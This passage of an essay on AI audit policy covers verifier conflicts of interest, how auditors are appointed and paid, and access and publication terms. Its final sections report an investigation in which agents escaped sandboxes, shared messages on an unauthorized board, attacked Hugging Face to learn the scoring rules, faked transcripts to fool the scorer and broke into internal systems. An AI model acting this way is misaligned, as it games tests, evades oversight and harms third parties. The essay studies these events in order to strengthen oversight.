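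AVERI doesn't plan to become a regular auditor, so these conflicts matter less than they would at a firm that signs audit opinions. They would matter more in its planned pilot audits, or if it began judging other auditors' work. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of the funding, but one donor could still have given 49 per cent of the $7.5 million, or nearly $3.7 million. *Support us* is more useful because it lists the amounts and dates of donations to Epoch AI, a research group that also has contracts with AI companies.

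### A disclosure test

A reader can ask any verifier for the following information.

| Question | What to ask for | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it depend on this developer? | Share of annual revenue, for the whole firm, the local office and the lead auditor's own clients | More than 10 to 15 per cent for the firm, or a dominant client for the lead auditor |
| What else does it sell the developer? | Audit fees and other fees, listed separately for three years | Other fees close to or above the audit fee |
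| Has it worked on what it is checking? | Every system, test or report it helped to produce | Any overlap with the audit |
| Who owns or funds it? | Names, amounts and dates for everyone providing over 5 per cent, with their stakes in AI developers | One dominant funder, or an owner with a stake in the developer |
| What ties do its staff have? | Shares, past jobs and current job talks with the developer | A lead auditor with shares or a pending job offer |
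| What does it get free? | Value of free model use, and who can withdraw it | Work that would stop if the developer withdrew it |
| Who else gains from the result? | Competitors among its clients or owners, and its own campaigns | A finding that directly helps one of them |

The thresholds are rough guides, and a verifier that exceeds one may still do good work. The answers mainly show readers which of the verifier's conclusions need extra evidence. A firm can usually give percentages without revealing confidential fees, so it would need a good reason to refuse. Andersen would have passed the firm-wide revenue test but failed the next two, because it earned $27 million in other fees and had itself advised on the partnerships.

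Payments that are small individually can together create a conflict of interest. MIT (2017) combines pay, sponsored travel and shares from the same organization when it assesses researchers' conflicts. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* limits the AI safety group's combined income from for-profit AI developers, including money from charities acting on their behalf, to 10 per cent of its revenue. This is stricter than a 10 per cent limit on each developer, which would allow five developers to provide 9 per cent each, or 45 per cent in total.

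### How far the usual defences hold

Reputation can keep verifiers honest, as they often argue, because nobody would pay for an opinion that nobody trusts, but only if leniency is likely enough to be exposed. Suppose Larkspur is worth $15 million to its auditor over five years, and a critical report carries a 40 per cent chance of losing the contract. The expected cost of honesty is then $6 million. If exposure of a lenient report would cost the auditor $60 million, leniency has the higher expected cost only when the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. In general, a firm that cares only about money has a reason to be honest when pL is greater than qV, where p is the chance of exposure, L the loss from it, q the chance that honesty loses the client, and V the client's value.

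Few outsiders can see the transcripts behind AI records, so the chance that anyone discovers a poor audit could be very low. Auditors' concern for their reputation would therefore protect the public better if someone regularly inspected their working papers. The effect of reputation also depends on whose opinion the auditor cares about. The public may value strictness, but a developer choosing an auditor may prefer a firm known for being easy to work with.

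Andersen's history shows how long an auditor's failures can take to damage its reputation. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty to settle charges over its audits of Waste Management, and it went on auditing large companies. It collapsed the following year, after the failure of Enron, another client, and a criminal conviction for obstructing investigators. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The damage to Andersen's reputation was severe, but it came too late to help Enron's employees and investors.

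Professional duty gives auditors a reason to resist pressure, especially if they can lose their licence for dishonesty. It protects better against fraud than against bias, because auditors can't correct a bias they haven't noticed. Andersen's accountants had licences and professional standards, and still failed. AI evaluators have much weaker safeguards so far. Their first shared standard, AEF-1, requires them to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence, but no licensing body can stop them from working.

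The best defence of letting auditors have some ties to AI developers is that requiring complete independence might leave nobody competent to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialized organizations testing frontier AI safety, and many of the field's experts own shares in its companies. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of AI developers do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This seems a fair compromise as long as the lead auditor makes the judgements rather than just signing a subcontractor's work.

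However, competence justifies accepting a conflict only when the verifier can't get the necessary knowledge any other way. Enron had formed 3,500 separate entities, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, so Andersen could have argued that only its own advisers understood the company. But an independent auditor could have interviewed those advisers and read their papers without letting them judge the result. Likewise, the engineers at Larkspur's contractor could explain the server crash to an auditor who had no part in building the test.

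## Appointing and paying the verifier

An auditor who had no part in building Larkspur's test could still depend on Larkspur for her job, because under nearly every AI audit law and bill so far, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Evidence from other fields suggests that this arrangement can ruin an audit even when the auditors are licensed and risk legal penalties.

### How audits became law

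In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their uses were. Lawmakers added an audit clause to its successor, SB 53, in July 2025, but removed it before passing the bill that September.

Illinois took up the idea in February 2025, when Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), a bill that would have made developers hire "a reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year. A similar duty became law through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. The text gives some reason to think that the audit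 duty is both sensible and light, and either could explain their support.

The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports could arrive well into 2028 or even in 2029. The audit covers only the section of the act that deals with frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor would check it only indirectly, because a developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow its framework. Yet Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law also provides for audits of incident reporting, which Illinois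 does not clearly require of its own auditors.

### What the ban on a financial interest covers

Illinois lets a large developer choose any third party with "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The choice doesn't need government approval. The main protection is that neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

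The legislature did not define "financial interest." In auditing, the term mostly means ownership, such as shares or loans. On that reading, the rule would work roughly as follows for Larkspur.

| Arrangement | Effect of the Illinois rule |
|---|---|
| The audit firm owns Larkspur shares, or Larkspur owns part of the firm | Forbidden |
| Larkspur pays a bonus for a clean report | Forbidden |
| Larkspur pays a flat $3 million a year | Allowed |
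| Larkspur hires a different firm after a critical report | Allowed |
| The lead auditor personally owns Larkspur shares | Unclear, because the ban names only the "third party"; the report must disclose the conflict |
| The audit firm also earns $4 million a year advising Larkspur on security | Unclear; the duty to follow generally accepted auditing standards might rule it out |

The serious gap is in the fourth row. Suppose the auditor reports Larkspur's 40 missing transcripts in 2028. Larkspur pays her in full, publishes her report with redactions, and gives the 2029 audit to a firm known for asking fewer questions. It has not tied any payment to her findings, so it has complied. Every other firm can see that she lost the work after reporting the missing transcripts, and the next auditor starts work knowing the same could happen to them.

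Illinois also has no rule requiring Larkspur to explain the change of auditor. Public companies in the United States must announce such a change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor, who then states in a letter whether the company's account is right. A similar rule for AI would cost almost nothing. It would give a strict auditor a chance to tell the Attorney General why she thinks she lost the work, although Larkspur could still replace her.

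A fixed term would do more. If Larkspur had to appoint its auditor for one non-renewable three-year term and could not dismiss it without the state's consent, the auditor could write a critical report in its first year without risking future audit fees. But Larkspur could still pick a lenient firm at the start, and firms would still compete to be picked.

### The rules in the FRONTIER Act bill

The U.S. House of Representatives text copies the Illinois wording on financial interests and fees for its yearly compliance audit, so it has the same gap. Very large developers would still retain the verifier for their adequacy assessment, but only from organizations that the Under Secretary of Commerce has licensed. To get a licence, an organization would have to show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry".

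That test could be hard to apply. Very few companies are big enough to need these assessments, so an organization that specialized in them might get all its income from three or four clients. The Under Secretary has yet to write the rules that would determine whether it counted as independent of the industry. The bill requires those rules to cover conflicts of interest and the disclosure of funding, but it doesn't say what they must forbid. The ban on paying for results appears only in the part about compliance audits, and neither that part nor the one about assessments restricts when a developer can switch verifiers. The bill also doesn't prevent one firm from doing both the assessments and the audits for the same developer.

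Two other provisions could make up for some of this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, so the government could get a second opinion on results it distrusted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the licensed organizations really are and how many there are.

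The timetable also depends on the supply of verifiers. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed organization within a year of the first licence being granted to an organization with capacity for the work. If no organization qualified, the duty would never start. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage in Illinois too, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. They suggest that developers start looking now and consider firms from related fields such as cybersecurity auditing.

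### When the rated party pays

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold securities built from mortgages could approach several agencies and use the one that gave the best rating. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that AI developers would shop for verifiers in the same way.

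A finding about credit rating agencies supports the comparison. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore already employed people who could see the risk, so hiring more experts would not have solved the problem.

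Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This doesn't prove that money caused the gap, because the agencies may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to see why any other difference would grow with the amount of business at stake.

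In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree that clients would pay them upfront. An agency would then keep its fee even if the client disliked the rating, but it could still lose the next job. Illinois's ban on paying for results likewise protects the fee for the current job but doesn't prevent the loss of future work.

Besides investors, AI developers' customers could pay for audits or insist on them. Miles Brundage told Kahn that big businesses buying AI models might demand audits as assurance that the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. A bank that buys Larkspur's model would want to know if it leaks customer data. The bank has less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid, because the damage would fall on someone else. Customer demand is therefore likely to produce good audits of reliability but weaker ones of catastrophic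 risk.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on appointing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute there had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution on three visits and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board, which could shut down a factory or cut off its electricity.

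This factory-audit system had most of the protections now proposed for AI. Auditors needed a certificate from the board and had to renew it every two years. Each audit team needed specified scientific qualifications and could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. Even so, the board, the auditors and the factories all privately agreed that the results were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

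In 2009 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a replacement. Of the 473 factories in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
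| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor | In practice almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 per cent of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely readings matched the repeats |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 6 per cent |

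To find out how often auditors lied, the researchers had the colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors did. Under the old system, the auditors' reported readings clustered just under the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

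Audit firms reported more truthfully when the factory couldn't choose or pay them and someone might repeat their readings. Nine firms worked under both the old and new systems in the first year and 15 in the second, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms alone.

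Pollution also fell in the factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to the summary. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, who faced the heaviest penalties once the board had accurate reports, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate is sensitive to a few very high readings and drops to about 0.11 if the top 1 per cent are capped, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the factories became. The state adopted the reforms in January 2015.

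The experiment can't show which changes produced the results, because every factory under the new system got all of them. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money without doing a better audit. With checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that factories would rehire them. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs would guess, even if they guessed honestly. The researchers found some non-experimental evidence, though, that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. The study lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

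### How much carries over to AI

Under the FRONTIER Act, a regulated company would pick and pay its own IVO from a licensed list, much as companies did with their verifiers under the old system in Gujarat. Nearly a third of the readings there were false, even though the rules provided for certificates, limits on tenure and disqualification. The federal scheme would not necessarily fail too, since the Under Secretary might police licences much harder than the pollution board did.

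The biggest difference is that a pollution limit is a number, so a second inspector can measure emissions from the same pipe ten days later and check the first reading. Some questions in an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. Anyone who counts Larkspur's transcripts will find 160 where there should be 200. If a second firm re-examined a random eight of Larkspur's 40 tasks, it would have about an 86 per cent chance of picking at least one of the eight whose runs were lost. Repeated checks, and even bonuses for accuracy, could work for this part of an audit.

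Bonuses for agreeing with a second assessor would work badly for an adequacy assessment. If one assessor thinks Larkspur's safeguards are strong enough and another disagrees, there is no correct measurement to compare their judgments with. The bonus would encourage assessors to guess what the second one will say. A regulator could still use a second assessment to find out how far competent people disagree, and to ask why.

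Gujarat also had many audit firms, 42 in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Suppose only four firms can audit a frontier developer, and two of them have conflicts of interest with Larkspur because one built its test network and the other employs its former head of safety. Choosing at random between the remaining two still takes the decision away from Larkspur, but the chosen firm knows that it will deal with the same few companies again and may want them as consulting clients.

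Learning how a frontier developer works also takes far longer than sampling wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn about a client. They also say that auditors in a market with few competitors may have a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight.

AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were before the reform, since many entered the field because they worry about AI's risks. If so, a reform would have less false reporting to remove. But nobody has measured how much false reporting there is among AI evaluators, and measuring it in Gujarat took unannounced repeat visits.

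### Six ways to appoint and pay

Separate bodies can choose the verifier, pay for its work and hold the power to end that work. Proposals for AI assign these roles in six main ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Developer | Developer | Developer | Lenient firms get the work |
| Licensed list | Developer, from approved firms | Developer | Developer, or the licensing authority | The same, unless the authority polices the list |
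| Assignment | An authority | Developer or a fund | The authority | Needs several qualified firms |
| Levy or pooled fund | The fund | All developers, perhaps with charities | The fund | Big contributors may try to steer it |
| Insurance | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, through its premium | Either side at renewal | Little reason to check for the worst disasters |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers or fees | Legislature or ministers | Scarce staff, political pressure |

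Under **free choice**, large developers hire their own auditor every year to check compliance. Illinois has this system, and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make it national. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), objects in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that this separates the builder from the tester less than the other leading proposals do. That criticism is fair of the audit. But OpenAI also wants the most capable developers to undergo separate technical assessments by organizations certified by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, so its full proposal is closer to a licensed list than Fathom suggests.

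The best argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that it can start now. A state agency with no AI specialists would struggle to judge which of three unproven firms is competent, whereas a developer can at least tell whether an auditor understands its systems. This supports beginning with free choice in 2028, but it is a weaker reason to keep it once the agency has read a few years of audit reports.

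**A licensed list.** The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the theory of regulatory markets, in which government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version modelled on bank supervision, and Fathom turned the idea into model legislation. Supporters think that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a government agency can, and that competition will push them to improve their methods.

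Competition could equally push verifiers to be lenient with their customers. Weil accepts that a government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but points out that it would need enough expertise to check their judgments, and a shortage of expertise was the reason for using private verifiers. This objection is strong for adequacy assessments but weaker for compliance audits, because an agency can hire one firm to repeat a sample of another's work even if it couldn't do all of that work itself. Fathom itself writes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification more naturally than mandatory certification. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

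Three states have considered the voluntary kind. California's SB 813, a failed bill that Fathom backed, would have let the state attorney general accredit private standard-setting bodies and would have shielded developers who met their standards from some lawsuits. A certificate's value to a developer would have depended on the lawsuits it prevented, so developers would have had a reason to find whichever body granted one most easily. Weil adds that a shielded developer would do only what the certificate required, even if it knew of a cheap way to reduce some other risk.

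Virginia decided in April 2026 to study the model before acting. In May, Connecticut passed a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certified companies will get some help in court but not complete immunity. Because the benefit is limited, companies should have less reason to press for easy certificates. The pilot will be most informative if the department records which companies approach several IVOs before choosing one, and how often each IVO refuses to certify a company. Because participation is voluntary, the pilot will reveal little about how a reluctant developer would behave.

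**Assignment by an authority.** Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Agencies could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. This is close to the Gujarat reform and, notably, comes from a company that would face such checks. However, Anthropic says only that agencies "could" do this. Its firm recommendation is that developers engage at least one qualified evaluator themselves, under rules that might include disclosure of shareholdings and a waiting period before evaluators take jobs in the industry.

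If the agency rated evaluators on how thorough their public reasoning was, they would write more thorough reports, but they might spend less effort on counting transcripts in a secure room, because nobody outside would see that work. The ratings should therefore also include the results of repeated checks.

A levy or pooled fund can pay verifiers without letting any developer decide who gets the money. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. Charities could contribute alongside the companies. Anthropic also recommends pooled or government funding.

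A voluntary fund would depend on its largest contributor much as a single auditor depends on a client. Suppose six developers need audits that cost $4 million each, and they share the $24 million bill in proportion to revenue. A company with half the combined revenue would pay $12 million, and it could threaten to withdraw whenever it disliked an audit. A compulsory levy removes that threat. Illinois already has a way to collect one, since large developers will pay the state proportionate fees to cover the cost of running the new law, according to Latham & Watkins. The legislature would have to amend the act before the state could spend such fees on audits.

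Paying from a levy also makes it easier to set an adequate fee. In Gujarat, the price of an audit had fallen below the cost of the work, because a factory that only wanted a signed report had no reason to pay for measurements. A developer might treat a compliance audit the same way. The authority could estimate how many days a proper audit takes and pay for all of them.

Illinois could combine these ideas without waiting for a large market of auditors. The state would keep a short list of qualified firms, exclude any with ties to the developer, assign one of the rest for a single three-year term, and pay it from the levy. A different firm would re-examine a fifth of the evidence each year. If only one firm were eligible, the developer would be no worse off than if it had chosen that firm itself, and the auditor would at least know the developer couldn't dismiss it.

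### Letting insurers do the checking

Weil would make insurers the verifiers by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Before selling a policy, an insurer would examine the developer or hire an expert firm to do so, and it could make continued cover depend on fixing any problems. The insurer would have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately, because it would lose money on claims if it missed a serious risk and charged too little, and would lose the customer to a rival if it exaggerated the risk.

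Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing body that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment would cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they want a safety mark they can trust. Drivers, however, often injure strangers, and car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Frontier AI is more like the car, because much of the harm would fall on people who never used the model.

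The argument works well for moderate harms. If a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $200 million in damage, the insurer will pay an average of $4 million a year. If missing transcripts misled the insurer into thinking the chance was 0.5 per cent, it would expect to pay only $1 million, and would lose about $3 million a year if it set the premium accordingly. It would therefore be willing to pay an auditor to find the transcripts.

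Insurance works much less well for the disasters that most concern legislators. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and Larkspur's policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected damage to the world is $100 million a year, but the expected cost to the insurer is only $500,000, so the insurer has little reason to spend millions investigating. Weil acknowledges this and does not claim that insurance can deal with the most extreme risks by itself. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for the risks the premium doesn't reflect. That oversight would need technical experts in government, which reduces one of the main advantages he claims for insurance.

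His better reply is that the same precautions often prevent both kinds of harm. The Hugging Face attack involved weak containment, which could lead to an ordinary insurance claim or to something far worse. An insurer that forced developers to monitor their test networks would reduce both risks. It might care less about whether a model gives good advice on building biological weapons, since the first claim from that kind of misuse may be an enormous one.

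Insurers may not be able to verify developers' records themselves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, so insurers learned to price risk without reducing it. CSIS is mostly concerned with businesses that use AI, and an insurer covering a frontier developer could demand much better access. But the insurer would still need someone to check the records, and CSIS recommends licensed verification organizations for that purpose. Insurance may therefore be a good way to decide who hires the verifier.

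Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that new standard forms for excluding AI from policies took effect in January 2026, and that deals such as Google's with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re remain exceptions. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and charged more when they were unsure of the risk. A developer whose secrecy made it hard to evaluate would then pay a higher premium. If the premium made a project unaffordable, he would take that as a sign that the system was working.

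The scheme also depends on courts making developers pay for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer that expects no successful lawsuits has no reason to look for danger.

For losses too large for one insurer, Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that shared liability would give developers a reason to watch each other and perhaps to form a mutual insurer, as many big US law firms have. A mutual would have the expertise, but competitors would be inspecting each other's most secret work and might all prefer to overlook a weakness they shared. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes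 catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money in advance, collect regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. They would want an independent estimate of the risk before buying, so verifiers would have paying customers other than the developers.

### Government as the tester

A government body can test models without depending on developers for its income. Anthropic thinks such a body could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but would let developers decide whether to release them.

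Public funding removes the commercial conflict of interest but can leave others. A government that buys AI models for its own agencies, or wants domestic companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, may not welcome a finding that delays a release. Ministers can also cut the budget of an institute that embarrasses them. Secure funding for several years, a right to publish, and a second opinion from a private verifier chosen by a different body would help.

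Staffing is the more immediate problem. OpenAI wants Congress to let CAISI pay competitive salaries and hire quickly, add to CAISI's duties gradually as it grows, and set a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed a deadline because it lacked people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The deadline would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also let Congress weaken the evaluations by underfunding them. A safer rule would let the developer release the model after a missed deadline only if a licensed private verifier, assigned by CAISI and paid from a levy, had done the evaluation instead.

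## Agreeing access, scope and the right to publish

An auditor can mislead the public if the developer controls what she sees, even if the state assigns and pays her. Suppose Larkspur gives its auditor the 160 surviving transcripts, tells her not to contact the contractor whose server crashed, and keeps the right to cut anything confidential from her report. She could honestly report that all 160 transcripts match the score sheet. Readers would take this as support for the 35 per cent score, although the 40 missing transcripts could change it.

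### Eight terms to settle first

The two sides should agree terms in writing before either knows what the evidence will show. The most important terms are the questions the auditor will be asked. She has reason to request the crash log if Larkspur asks whether the 35 per cent is reliable, but not if it asks only whether the transcripts match the scores. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it lets outside teams use their own methods in open-ended tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope as they work, because some problems only become visible partway through. Developers have a fair reason to prefer a fixed list of questions, since it limits how much secret material they must share. One compromise is a list that the verifier can add to, with the right to publish any question the developer refuses.

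The agreement also has to fix the period covered. If that period runs only from the first known attack until the attack stops, it leaves out earlier warnings and the clean-up. The developer usually proposes the dates because it knows the events, so it should give its reasons and let the verifier sample records from a few weeks on either side.

The third term is which systems and staff the verifier can reach. It is much better for her to search the logs herself than to ask for files, since she can only ask for files she knows about. A list of approved interviewees has a similar weakness, because the engineer who saw Larkspur's server crash may not be on it. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can.

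Rules on notes and copying protect secrets but can leave a verifier without her own evidence. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. A verifier working this way depends on the company for access to her own working papers. The company could store a sealed copy of them that neither side can change, in case someone later questions her work.

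The time allowed for the work should depend on when the evidence arrives. If Larkspur grants ten days but doesn't produce the server logs until the ninth, the auditor has only one day to examine the key evidence.

A redaction clause should state who can cut text, on what grounds, and whether the verifier may tell readers about the cuts. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidentiality. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk based on non-public information, so METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The monitoring pilot had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public received a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut.

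Anyone with the right to review a report can use that right to delay publication unless the agreement sets a deadline. The summary of the monitoring pilot came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Some delay makes sense while a security flaw remains open, but the agreement should say how long the delay can last. Finally, the agreement should say who receives the report first, because that reader can prepare a defence or press for changes before anyone else sees it.

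### Six days at OpenAI

For example, OpenAI and the three investigators behind METR and Redwood Research's August report on the Hugging Face attack agreed on seven questions on 29 July: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

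The investigators agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. The agreed scope therefore covered mostly the models' conduct and excluded several questions about the company's.

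OpenAI set an 18-day window for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store that agents later used as a message board, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators could not verify the start date. Nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, so the report describes in detail about one week of a longer series of events.

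During that week, METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free model access for their analysis. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

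The data was far from complete at first. OpenAI began with about 80 selected transcripts and added about 200 when the investigators asked for a broader set. The investigators received the full message board late on the last day of what was meant to be their only visit. On 3 August they proposed a wider search, but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose publication without the search because collecting more data would take time. During a second visit, the investigators found signs that they had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then checked and estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent. It invited them back for a third visit and provided a much larger set. The investigators estimate that the final data covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

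The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, which bears directly on whether the attack met California's definition of a reportable deception. If the investigators had published after the second visit, the public would not have known about the faking.

The investigators found that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring software. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in case the software checked how they had got each answer, which OpenAI had never set it up to do. OpenAI had thought they were looking for the test's answers, but they had already worked out how to generate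 these.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked commands or results, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automatic scorer. METR and Redwood found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This supports OpenAI's side of the argument over deception, but the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They used the model because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). In one case, it summarized an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

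OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They wrote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

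Readers could not learn from METR's report whether OpenAI's safeguards had been reasonable, whether the agents had used the same board to attack other companies, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The report was much longer than OpenAI's, at 91 pages to 37, as Forlini notes, but readers could not treat it as confirmation of OpenAI's account, because the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

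The question of a wider pattern soon became important. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. In November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The August report can't help a court assess his claim about the other 79.

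### Whether limited access beat none

In the reader comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one person called the investigating team far too small and asked why nobody from outside had investigated the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Another argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and decide whether to invite the investigators again. That reader wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

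A third commenter thought the report was limited but "much better than just having a first party report". The record supports this view, since the investigators' questions led OpenAI to produce several times as much data as it had first offered, and the larger set revealed the faked transcripts. OpenAI also deserves some credit, because it could have stopped after the first visit.

Limited access would be worse than none if the word "independent" reassured people about things that nobody outside the developer had checked. That is less likely if the verifier may publish a list of what was excluded from the review. OpenAI agreed to this at the outset, and the investigators described the exclusions in detail. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI managed the danger.

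### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

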